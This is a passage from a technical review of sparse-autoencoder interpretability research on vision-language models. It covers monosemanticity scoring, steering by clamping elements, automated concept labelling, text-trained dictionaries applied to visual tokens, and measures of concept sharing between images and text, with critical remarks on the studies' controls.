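|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L, four layers and the output | 1 to 64 times the vector length | BatchTopK, 20 | ImageNet |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L, six layers | 32,768 | L1 penalty | ImageNet |
| Zhao and colleagues | Encoders of Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-4B; language model of LLaVA-1.5-13B, layer 39 | 20,000, plus 10,000 at a second level | TopK, 6 and 2 | Four image datasets |
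| Zhang and colleagues | Language model of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, layer 25 | 131,072 | TopK, 256 | About 779,000 fine-tuning examples with images and text |

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* reuses the SAE from the last row. SAE-V, which Lou and colleagues introduced in 2025, is also applied inside the language model. As Lim and colleagues describe it, SAE-V decomposes an intermediate layer and uses the activations to assess how well the images and texts in a dataset match. If a model trains better on data selected this way, the activations must contain useful information about the data, but that would not show that any particular element is labeled correctly.

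All the dictionaries in the table come from still images, with or without text. Zhao and colleagues list audio and video among the modalities their study doesn't cover.

### Measuring whether an element sticks to one concept

Pach and colleagues proposed a score for monosemanticity, the degree to which an element responds to a single concept. For element $k$, they rescale its activations on a set of images so that they run from 0 to 1, and call the result $a_n$ for image $n$. They also compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$ with a separate encoder, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the element:

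$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose an element has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots and 0.2 on a photograph of a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is $0.756 / 1.16 \approx 0.65$. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, not by the sum of the weights. An element active on one image in a hundred could then score no more than about 0.0001, so the reported scores of up to 1.00 make sense only as a weighted average.)

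In a user study with 1,000 questions and 71 participants, people chose which of two sets of images looked more focused on a single thing. The majority choice agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, little better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore separates clear elements from muddled ones well, but does not reliably rank elements with similar scores.

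The best CLIP neurons scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best elements of a BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the dictionary was as large as the original layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as large. The 1.00 overstates the improvement because a larger dictionary has more chances of a high maximum, and an element that activates on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. The comparison at equal size is fairer, though sparsity alone explains some of the gap. A raw neuron usually activates at least slightly on almost every image, so its score averages over many unrelated pairs.

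### Steering a language model through its encoder

A concept in the encoder can affect what the language model writes. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP and LLaVA's connector, set one element's activation to a chosen value at every patch, and passed the reconstructed vectors to the connector. They report that this can add the element's concept to LLaVA's answers or remove it, without changing the language model.

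Zhao and colleagues tested the same idea with numbers, using their SAE in the encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. It has two levels. The first is an ordinary SAE with 20,000 elements. The second takes the first level's concept vectors as its input instead of tokens, and groups them under broader concepts, for example "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle". The researchers picked ten groups and 100 images for each. They then set the elements in a group to three times their typical activation to insert the concept, or to minus three times that value to suppress it. Four language models judged whether the resulting captions expressed the concept. Their average success rates were:

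| Intervention | Insertion | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| One random element | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Matched group from another type of SAE | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single element of the group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the best single element and one random element, because both change a single activation. The best element does better, which shows that its direction matters, not just the disturbance. The whole group does better still, but the table doesn't include the proper control, an equally large group of random elements. The steered captions rarely gained or lost unrelated concepts, but the researchers checked only 20 such concepts, most of which were rare in the captions before steering.

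These experiments show that the language model's output depends on the encoder's output, but the same concept vector may not exist inside the language model, because the connector and later layers may transform it.

### Linking encoder concepts to words by attention

Lim and colleagues chose the encoder deliberately, to avoid the complications that the connector and the mixing of image and text introduce. To find out which concepts the language model draws on for a particular word, they use the attention from that word to the patches, averaged over all layers and heads. If $\alpha_i$ is this average for patch $i$ and $c_{ik}$ is the activation of element $k$ there, the element's relevance to the word is

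$$r_k = \sum_i \alpha_i c_{ik}.$$

An element for water might have an activation of 2 on 100 patches that each receive 0.001 of the attention, while an element for a kayak has an activation of 5 on four patches that each receive 0.05. A plain average over the patches gives water a score ten times higher than the kayak's, but weighting the activations by attention and summing them gives 0.2 for water and 1.0 for the kayak.

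The VisualScratchpad tool then groups elements that are relevant to the same words and lets the user set them to zero. Grouping helps because when several elements represent almost the same concept, removing just one has little effect. When LLaVA-NeXT-8B captioned an underwater photograph, removing any one of four groups deleted only the matching part of the caption.

Lim and colleagues used the tool to diagnose three kinds of failure:

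- **Poor alignment with the wording.** Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, the model answered "surface", although it attended to the hand and elements for knitted gloves were active there. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten".
- **Misleading concepts.** The model said that an elderly person with a walker was sitting. Elements for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".
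- **Unused alternatives.** The model described an optical illusion as a duck, although elements for rabbits were also active. Suppressing the duck elements and amplifying the rabbit ones produced a description of a rabbit.

The last two cases include interventions, so they are better supported than the first. Mentioning a mitten points the model to a specific object and makes one answer more likely, whether or not poor alignment caused the original mistake. An average attention weight also doesn't show what information moved from a patch to a word. Each diagnosis rests on a single image, which demonstrates the tool but doesn't show how common the failure is.

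### Labelling elements inside the language model

Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They used the model's fine-tuning data, in the same format, so the SAE processed images and text together. Doubling the dictionary to 262,144 elements did not reduce the loss further.

Nobody could label 131,072 elements by hand, so a larger multimodal model did the work in four steps:

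1. Pass 46,684 images through the model and average each element's activation over the 576 patches of the basic image.
2. Take the five images with the highest averages and cover all but the most active patches in black.
3. Ask LLaVA-OneVision-72B what the visible regions have in common. It may answer that it finds no common pattern.
4. Shorten its answer to a brief label, such as "railway tracks".

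Averaging in the first step favours concepts that cover much of the picture. A small object that activates an element at 50 on four patches gives an average of $4 \times 50 / 576 \approx 0.35$, while a faint response of 1 on every patch gives an average of 1. An element for small birds could therefore get its label from images where it responds weakly to a large stretch of sky. Taking the maximum over patches would avoid this, but it could select images because of a single odd patch.

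The black mask causes a different problem because it hides context from the model that writes the label. By layer 25, earlier attention layers could have moved information from one patch to another, often more than once, so an element may respond to a patch because of something in the masked part of the picture.

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels on 5,000 elements by using an image-segmentation system to mark out whatever each label named. They measured how well this region matched the element's active patches by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. They also computed a CLIP score between the label and the images.

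| Type of concept | IoU | IoU, random images | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.007 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.01 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 0.60 |
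| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.75 |

An IoU of 0.20 is modest, since two regions of equal size reach it when a third of each overlaps the other. Some low scores may reflect errors in the segmentation, because Zhang and colleagues found that labels with a low IoU could still describe the active patches well. Human judges approved 75% of the labels they checked, which supports this to some extent, but they checked only 60. GPT-4o checked 600 labels and approved 89%.

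Random images are a weak baseline because most don't contain what the label names. A better control would keep the same five images but use the active patches of a different element. If "railway tracks" fitted those patches almost as well, the label would describe the photographs rather than the element.

In a smaller comparison of three layers, with 100 elements examined, the average IoU was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32, so the method finds nameable elements well before the last layers. For InstructBLIP-7B, which compresses an image into 32 tokens, the CLIP score was 28.0, compared with 17.7 for random images. The researchers could not compute an IoU for this model because its tokens don't correspond to patches.

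### Clamping an element

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the elements affect the model's output. They fixed ("clamped") one activation at a high value for every token and passed the reconstruction to the next layer. When asked about its feelings, the model normally replied that it was just an AI and had none, but with an element for joy and celebration clamped at 50, it answered "happiness". Another element, labeled from images, responded to pictures of people eating. Clamping it also changed a story the model told from a prompt with no image, making one of the two characters greedy.

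In the one systematic test, Zhang and colleagues clamped each of 100 object elements while the model described a plain white image, and only 11 changed the description. They caution that such tests depend heavily on the prompt and that other elements may counteract the change. Clamping at layer 25 also leaves only seven layers in which the change can take effect. Still, even when an element's label fits the images, turning the element up evidently won't always make the model mention the concept.

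They also studied one hallucination in detail. Asked whether Bolivia covers part of the Amazon Basin according to a map that doesn't show Bolivia, the model said yes. To trace the answer, let $d$ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Setting element $k$ to zero at token $i$ changes $d$ by approximately

$$I_{ik} \approx -c_{ik}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial c_{ik}}.$$

Measuring the changes exactly would take a separate run of the model for each active element at each token, or $256 \times 576 = 147{,}456$ runs for the basic image alone. The approximation estimates all of them from a single gradient calculation.

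The elements that favoured "yes" were active on place names and the legend in the map, and on the word "Bolivia" in the question. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model attended to the right parts of the map but based its answer on background knowledge. They then clamped an element for the word "Barcelona" on street signs, to direct the model towards text in the image, and the model replied that the map didn't give enough information. Clamping an element for "Los" on traffic signs also removed the "yes". Their explanation is appealing, but clamping an element for lampposts might have had the same effect simply by disturbing the model, and they report no such control for this example.

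### Separating visual tokens from word tokens

Zhang and colleagues label their SAE's elements using only image patches, although the SAE also processes words, so an element labelled "black and white photographs" might respond more strongly to the phrase "black and white" than to any picture. Of the studies covered here, only *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* reports visual and word tokens separately. For each of the first 5,000 elements of its SAE, it collects the five examples with the highest average activation over visual tokens and the five with the highest average over word tokens. A larger model then proposes one label from the image regions and another from the highlighted words.

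The result was 2,291 textual concepts, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. The other 2,107 elements, 42% of the total, received no label. An element counted as multimodal if its two labels had a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to the text encoders of both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. The number of multimodal concepts depends heavily on this threshold. Of 249 elements examined, 223 would qualify at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. Short phrases on unrelated topics can also have a fairly high cosine similarity in such encoders, so one would need to compare mismatched pairs of labels to judge how much similarity 0.8 indicates. The counts also vary with the data. Among the first 1,000 elements, 19 were multimodal with LLaVA-NeXT's data and nine with questions about COCO images.

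Textual labels can be broader than the tokens they describe. In all the examples for the element labeled "preparation and strategy in sports", the highlighted word is "turn", in sentences about players waiting to bat. The element may respond to "turn" in that context and to nothing else about sport.

The study reports much better visual labels than Zhang and colleagues obtained. The main change is that the labelling model is also given each image's question and answer. To test a label, CLIP is used to compare the images behind it with all the labels, and the label passes if it ranks first. 45% of the new labels passed, compared with 15% of the old ones. But the old method labelled 1,391 elements and the new one only 602, counting visual and multimodal concepts together. If the percentages apply to all of them, about 271 labels passed with the new method and 209 with the old one. Much of the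 improvement may therefore come from rejecting doubtful elements. A smaller set of labels also makes it easier for the right one to rank first.

Showing the question and answer can also lead the larger model to base its label on the text instead of the patches. If the question contains the word "kayak", the model may write "kayak" when the visible regions contain only water. Its instructions are to rely mainly on the images, but the study reports no test with a mismatched question.

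In a short steering experiment, the study clamps one concept of each type at 60, nearly 20 times the average activation, while the model writes a story. The changes were generally larger when the prompt included an image, and largest for the multimodal concept. These differences may be specific to the three examples, because the experiment tested only one element per type and included no random elements for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used values of 50, which were also far above the normal range of the same SAE.

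### Many patches, few words

Images affect the training of an SAE as well as its labelling. LLaVA-NeXT can turn one image into 2,880 visual tokens. If the accompanying conversation has 200 word tokens, the SAE processes about 14 visual tokens for every word token. Vector length can give visual tokens even more influence on training. For the same relative error, a vector ten times as long contributes 100 times as much to the squared error. The long visual tokens that Krojer and colleagues measured in models with a frozen language model would therefore dominate the loss unless training rescaled them.

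It is therefore surprising that textual concepts outnumber visual ones by almost five to one among the elements examined. One possible reason is that image patches are often nearly identical. A clear sky may produce nearly the same vector in 200 patches, so a few elements can describe them all. Words in the same conversation differ much more. A labelling model may also find a common topic more easily in five highlighted sentences than in five mostly black images.

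Repeated tokens can also make an SAE look better than it is. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the visual tokens were nearly the same in every image. A dictionary can reconstruct these tokens almost perfectly with a few elements that carry no information about the image, which lowers the average error even if the informative tokens are still poorly reconstructed. One remedy is to sample only a few tokens from each image. Pach and colleagues trained the SAE for their steering experiments on two random patches per image, though random sampling will still often select background.

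It is unclear how an SAE represents concepts that extend over many patches, because it decomposes each token separately. A dog that covers 60 patches might activate one "dog" element on all of them, or different elements for fur, ears and paws. The loss does not favour the whole object over its parts, and it does not require any single activation to represent how the parts fit together. Grouping related elements, as Zhao and colleagues do, could help, but their method groups concept vectors that point in similar directions, and the vectors for an ear and a paw need not be similar.

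Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of a good grouping doesn't penalise duplicates. For each first-level element, they average the embeddings of the images that activate it, weighted by activation, and then compute the mean cosine similarity between these averages within each group. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the mean score across groups was 0.90 on ImageNet and 0.94 on COCO. The strongest alternative, a Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, scored 0.75 and 0.81. But the median group on COCO scored 0.997, and elements for different things, such as trucks and jeeps, should not have almost identical average embeddings. The high score suggests that many groups consist of near-copies of one element, or of elements that respond to the same few photographs.

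The training objective may even make the first level's concept vectors more alike within each group. The second level has to reconstruct these vectors, which is easiest if those in a group are identical, and in the full method the reconstruction loss can also change the vectors. In a test on the encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, the average score on ImageNet fell from 0.78 to 0.63 when Zhao and colleagues prevented these changes.

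The LLaVA-1.5-13B dictionary is also the only one of Zhao and colleagues' three that sits inside a language model. Its position, at layer 39 of 40, limits what it can reveal. If the count starts at zero, this is the last layer, and the visual tokens there can no longer affect the answer. They also don't specify whether the vectors came from visual tokens, word tokens or both.

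## Dictionaries learned from text, applied to visual tokens

An SAE trained on images and text together can learn separate concept vectors for each, and the degree of separation depends on the training data as well as the model. An SAE trained only on text learns all its concept vectors from word tokens, so none are specific to images. If it still reconstructs visual tokens accurately from a few active concept vectors, and the labels of those vectors fit the picture, then visual tokens consist largely of directions that the model also uses for words.

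Accuracy alone would prove little, because some combination of 16,384 concept vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate almost any vector, including random noise. But approximating noise would require a great many active elements, so the number of active elements is as informative as the error.

### Why the language model has to stay frozen

The test is hard to interpret if the language model was fine-tuned on images, as LLaVA-1.5's was. Fine-tuning also changes the vectors for words, so an SAE built for the original model might fit visual tokens badly only because it no longer fits any tokens well. *MMDiff*, a set of SAEs for comparing models, was trained on the text positions of PaliGemma 2 and compared with SAEs for the original Gemma 2 language model.

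A good fit would be ambiguous too, because fine-tuning might have taught the layers to make visual tokens word-like. With a frozen language model, only the connector learns from images. A single-matrix connector is the cleanest case, since it can rotate and stretch the encoder's vectors but can't transform them nonlinearly.

### Three measures that converge near layer 18

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear adapter between them. The combined model scored 39.6% on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is larger and has a fine-tuned language model.

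The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on text for every layer of Gemma 2. For the $N = 256$ visual tokens of an image, Venhoff and colleagues computed the reconstruction error at layer $l$ and the share of the dictionary that was active:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_l^i - \mathrm{SAE}_l(h_l^i)\rVert^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{SAE}}}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert c_l^i\rVert_0\right).$$

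Here $\lVert c_l^i\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero activations for token $i$, and $d_{\text{SAE}}$ is the number of dictionary elements. If 100 of 16,384 elements are active on average, $S_l$ is about 0.006.

The baseline used text-only versions of 5,000 examples. Each prompt gave the model the correct answer, which contained the relevant visual information, and then the question. The baseline also helps account for a small mismatch, since the SAEs came from the base version of Gemma-2-2b and may fit the instruction-tuned version slightly worse even on text.

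The third measure was whether the elements' labels matched the image. Venhoff and colleagues first removed elements that were active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text used to write the labels. For each of 1,000 images, they took the three strongest elements across all visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the image.

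All three measures converged around layer 18. Before that, visual tokens had high errors and activated many elements, and the elements' labels rarely fit. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with language features in the early layers and that the mapping is complete by the middle-to-late layers. The evidence doesn't show that the mapping is complete, because the label match covers only three of the elements active on 256 tokens.

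They don't describe a comparison with shuffled images, in which GPT-4o would judge the same labels against a different picture. As in the LatentLens test, one fitting label is enough, so the chance level could be considerable. It could produce a steep rise only if it increased in later layers. That might happen if elements in those layers have broader labels, or labels that more often name visible things, because the judge would then accept more of them for any image.

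### Dolphins, skyscrapers and clouds

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, provide a rough substitute for the missing control, because they counted elements by image class. They ran 100 images from each of 100 classes through a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B and applied SAEs trained on text. After discarding elements that occurred more than 1,000 times, they listed the most frequent ones for several classes. The number in brackets is how many of the 100 images in the class had the element:

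| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Recipes and server deployment (30) | A book, *The Blue Zones* (25) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Oceanic fauna (77) |
| Skyscraper | Property listings and offices (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather conditions (24) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

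An element that occurs at most 1,000 times averages at most ten images per class, so 88 dolphins out of 100 is far above chance. The labels also become more relevant with depth, as in the study by Venhoff and colleagues.

But an element can pick out a class reliably and still have the wrong label. At layer 10, the second most frequent element for skyscrapers had a label about character names and storytelling (62 images), and the one for clouds had a label about ageing skin (59). A judge who needs only one of three labels to match would overlook both. At layer 12, the second most frequent element for clouds had a label about cloud computing (89). A picture of a cloud may therefore activate an element for the *word* "cloud", which would be a striking case of an element shared between text and images.

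However, the pooling method that Gallifant and colleagues describe sums activations over a whole sequence, so words in the prompt may have contributed to the results. The language model had also been trained on images. The results are therefore suggestive, but a frozen language model would allow a cleaner test.

### What a bad fit can mean

A high error in early layers doesn't show that images and words use different concept vectors there, because the average visual token $\mu_V$ may simply be far from the average word token. The SAE subtracts an offset $b$ that it learned from text, which leaves

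$$h - b = (\mu_V - b) + \sum_k c_k u_k.$$

The dictionary now has to reconstruct $\mu_V - b$ as well as the concepts. This may take many elements unrelated to the picture, so the reconstruction error and the number of active elements can rise even if images and words share every concept vector $u_k$.

The length of visual tokens can have a similar effect. Gemma Scope consists mainly of JumpReLU SAEs, in which an element is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), scales the training vectors by a fixed number so that the text vectors have a mean squared length of 1. Because the number is fixed, a visual token ten times as long as a typical word token is still ten times too long after scaling.

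For example, with four elements, a threshold of 1 and no offsets, a word token might produce values of 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so only one element is active. A visual token that points in the same direction but is ten times as long would produce 20, 4, 3 and 2, so all four are active. The error $E_l$ also grows with the token's length because the formula does not divide by that length.

Krojer and colleagues often measured differences at least this large in models with a frozen language model, though none of those models used Gemma. Residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, so part of the convergence near layer 18 might come from word-token vectors growing closer in length to visual-token vectors.

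In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same late convergence in two sizes of Gemma 2 but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the LLaMA model, visual tokens had high errors, activated many elements and had a low label match at every layer. Yet with DINOv2 as its encoder, the model scored 41.0% on GQA, close to the 43.5% of the Gemma-2-2b version. A model can evidently use visual tokens that don't fit its text dictionary at any layer. However, it is odd that a model with 8 billion parameters did no better than one with 2 billion, so the connector may have been poorly trained.

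### Why LatentLens and the SAEs disagree

Using LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues found most visual tokens interpretable from the input onwards in most of the models they built. Venhoff and colleagues, using SAEs, found little that was interpretable before the middle of the network. The studies used different language models and different criteria. LatentLens requires a fitting word for a particular patch, while the SAE test requires one fitting label for a whole image. The SAE test is more lenient in this respect, so the criteria don't explain why Venhoff and colleagues found less that was interpretable.

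The two results may be compatible because the methods compare visual tokens with different text representations, although this is an inference that neither study reports. Venhoff and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to visual tokens at the same layer, and each SAE contains only directions that occur in text at that layer. In early layers, word tokens have gathered little context, so the dictionary may contain an element for the word "ear" but nothing for the ear of a furry animal. LatentLens can match visual tokens with text from other layers, and its best matches for early visual tokens usually come from the middle layers. Early visual tokens could therefore closely resemble text representations from later layers but not those on which the early SAEs were trained.

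This explanation probably covers only part of the delay. In Krojer and colleagues' models, visual tokens began to match word tokens from their own layer at about layer 8, a quarter of the way through a 32-layer network. At the same relative depth, the SAEs for Gemma should start to fit at around layer 7, or at around layer 13 if the leap is to layer 16, but the measured convergence is at layer 18. The explanation also can't explain why the visual tokens in LLaMA-3.1 did not fit the SAEs of any layer, including the middle ones.

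The differences in average and length could explain the gap, because an SAE is sensitive to both. LatentLens uses cosines, so length does not affect it, and an offset shared by all visual tokens does not necessarily ruin its ranking.

The deciding test is to apply a mid-layer SAE to early visual tokens. Gemma Scope provides all the SAEs required, but both Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues paired every layer with its own SAE. A convincing version would need some care, because mid-layer SAEs learned from longer vectors and might fit long visual tokens better for that reason alone. One would first replace the average visual token with the average word token from the SAE's own layer, and scale the remainder to the usual length there. The outcomes would then point to different causes:

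- If the early SAE fits the adjusted tokens well, the original misfit came from the average or the length.
- If only the mid-layer SAE fits, early visual tokens do resemble mid-layer text.
- If neither fits, LatentLens may be detecting a loose resemblance that covers only a small part of each token.

Early word tokens should also go through the mid-layer SAE. If the SAE fits them as well as it fits the visual tokens, the good fit only shows that the SAE can fit many kinds of input.

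### Training the connector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues took a different approach to the early layers. Their method, VISTA, trains the connector to produce visual tokens that the text SAEs can reconstruct. The encoder, language model and SAEs all stay frozen, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(h_l) - h_l\rVert^2,$$

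where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss on the words of the answer and $M$ is the set of constrained layers. Constraining more layers improved the label match up to a point, but the first five layers gave the best compromise with accuracy.

With this loss, visual tokens matched the error and sparsity of text from the first layer, in both LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma. This mainly shows that the training worked, since its goal was a low error. The error also depends on vector length, so training could lower it by shortening the visual tokens. The label match is more informative because the loss doesn't use labels. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2b, the match was on average about three times as high as without the constraint. It reached 0.63 on ordinary images and 0.58 on 500 clip-art pictures, sketches, paintings and similar images, although the connector was trained mainly on photographs. Like Venhoff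 and colleagues, Kravets and colleagues describe no control with shuffled images.

The effect on accuracy varied. With DINOv2, the GQA score fell from 43.5% to 42.1% in Gemma-2-2b but rose from 41.0% to 51.6% in LLaMA-3.1. With CLIP and Gemma-2-9b, it fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

A label can fit the image as a whole but appear on the wrong patch. To test this, Kravets and colleagues took strongly active elements whose labels named a visible object and checked whether the most active patch lay inside the object's bounding box. In Gemma-2-2b, the patch was inside the box in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA (another encoder trained on images alone) and only 20.1% with CLIP. The chance of a random patch landing in the box is proportional to the box's size, so the figure for CLIP may be close to chance.

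### Removing and replacing objects

If a visual token contains the text SAE's vector for "cat", subtracting that vector should remove the cat from the model's description. Kravets and colleagues tried this on 100 COCO photographs in which the target object covered 2% to 30% of the image. They subtracted ten times the target object's concept vector, or added ten times the vector for a different object, at the patches inside the target object's bounding box in the first three layers of Gemma.

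A language model scored each new description 2 if the edit worked and any new details were in the picture, 1 if the edit worked but the description included invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. The lower two rows show edits with SAEs in the vision encoder, for comparison.

| Set-up | Removal: scores of 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: scores of 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, with SAE loss | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
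| DINOv2, without | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |
| I-JEPA, with SAE loss | 8 / 25 / 67 | 0.41 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA, without | 8 / 18 / 74 | 0.34 | 20 / 9 / 71 | 0.49 |
| CLIP, with SAE loss | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, without | 13 / 20 / 67 | 0.46 | 16 / 6 / 78 | 0.38 |
| VisionSAE in CLIP, all patches | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE in CLIP, object's patches | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

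The paper's headline gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement compare the top row with the better of the two encoder methods on each task. The methods being compared differ in both the encoder and the place of the edit. For removal, the outright failure rates are almost identical (4 and 5 out of 100), and the whole gain comes from fewer invented details.

Replacing an object is stronger evidence than removing one, because almost any disturbance might make an object disappear from a description, and the table includes no random vectors of the same size for comparison. A random vector is very unlikely to produce a specific new object, but VISTA with DINOv2 did so in 87 of 100 cases. Removal often had strange results. For example, subtracting "cat" from a picture of a cat on a couch led the model to describe a person with a red scarf.

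Comparing the first two rows suggests that the SAE loss makes the text vectors work on visual tokens. Token length could again explain some of the difference. If the unconstrained connector produces longer tokens, the same edit has less effect on them, and a fair comparison would also try larger multiples. With CLIP, the SAE loss made editing slightly worse, which fits the finding that concepts often appear on the wrong patches.

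Kravets and colleagues present the edits as causal evidence that visual tokens lie within the space the text SAE describes. This holds for visual tokens from a connector trained to place them there. VISTA shows that text concept vectors can carry visual information in a form that a frozen language model can use, but not that ordinary models represent images this way. Unless length explains them, the failures without the SAE loss suggest that ordinary models don't do this in early layers.

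### Text-trained SAEs in developers' own models

*Line of Sight* (2025) recounts an early observation from Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs trained only on text had found multimodal concepts in Claude, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If an element learned from text about the bridge also responds to photographs of it, that is good evidence that text and images share a direction for that concept. But one example doesn't show how many other elements behave the same way, or how much of a visual token they explain.

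The design also differs from that of Venhoff and colleagues because Claude already accepted images when Anthropic trained the SAEs. The text vectors therefore came from the finished multimodal model, which avoids the problem of an SAE that no longer fits the text tokens. But the language model may have developed the shared direction because it learned from images, so the result doesn't show whether training on text alone would have produced it.

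Gemma Scope 2 has the same design. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, on text from the models' pretraining distribution. For the instruction-tuned versions, they continued training the SAEs on chats. The three largest models also accept images, so researchers can apply these SAEs to visual tokens without training anything, including mid-layer SAEs to early tokens. At selected layers, the dictionaries have up to about a million elements, compared with 16,384 in the experiments with VISTA on Gemma 2. The larger dictionaries may help with rare visual concepts that a smaller one can express only through broader concepts.

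## Whether images and words use the same concept vectors

An SAE trained on both images and text may use some of its elements for both and others for only one. Researchers have counted the elements in each group, and the counts depend a good deal on how they train the SAE.

Most of these studies examined CLIP-type models, which are simpler than multimodal language models. A CLIP-type model has separate encoders for images and text, and turns a whole image or caption into a single vector, called a pooled embedding. Training typically makes an image's embedding similar to that of its own caption. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) instead trained SAEs on tokens inside a language model.

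### Measures of sharing

The simplest measure is how an element divides its activity between images and text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, define the modality score of element $k$ as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[c_k]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[c_k] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[c_k]},$$

where $c_k$ is its activation. An element that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. With an average activation of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions, the score is 0.75.

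A score of 0.5 doesn't show that an element means the same thing in both modalities, since it could respond equally often to dogs in photographs and cars in captions. Inside a language model, the length of the visual token vectors would also distort the score. If an element contributes the same proportion of visual and text token vectors, but the visual vectors are ten times as long, its score is $10/11 \approx 0.91$.

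Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. They then computed the correlation between the activations of each image element and each text element across matched pairs of images and captions. If an image element is active on photographs of baseball, and a text element is active on the captions of the same photographs, the two probably represent the same concept. This comparison doesn't use the directions of the concept vectors, so measuring the cosine between them is a separate test.

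Papadimitriou and colleagues combine the two properties in a bridge score. For image element $i$ and text element $j$ it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_i^{\text{image}}\, c_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,\cos(u_i, u_j),$$

with the average taken over matched pairs. The score finds candidates for shared concepts, but it favours elements that are active very often. Suppose two elements for buses have activations of 2 and 1.5 on the 1% of pairs that show a bus, and their vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Their bridge score is $0.01 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.015$. Two elements with an activation of 1 on every image and every caption score 0.05 even if their cosine is only 0.05. A correlation would not reward the second pair, because their activations never vary. A high bridge score also can't serve as independent evidence that paired elements point the same way, since the cosine is already part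 of the score.

### Single-modality elements with related directions

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In all four models, the modality scores of the SAE elements clustered at 0 and 1. The division was even sharper when they weighted each element by its "energy" (its average activation). Almost all of the reconstruction therefore came from elements that responded to a single modality.

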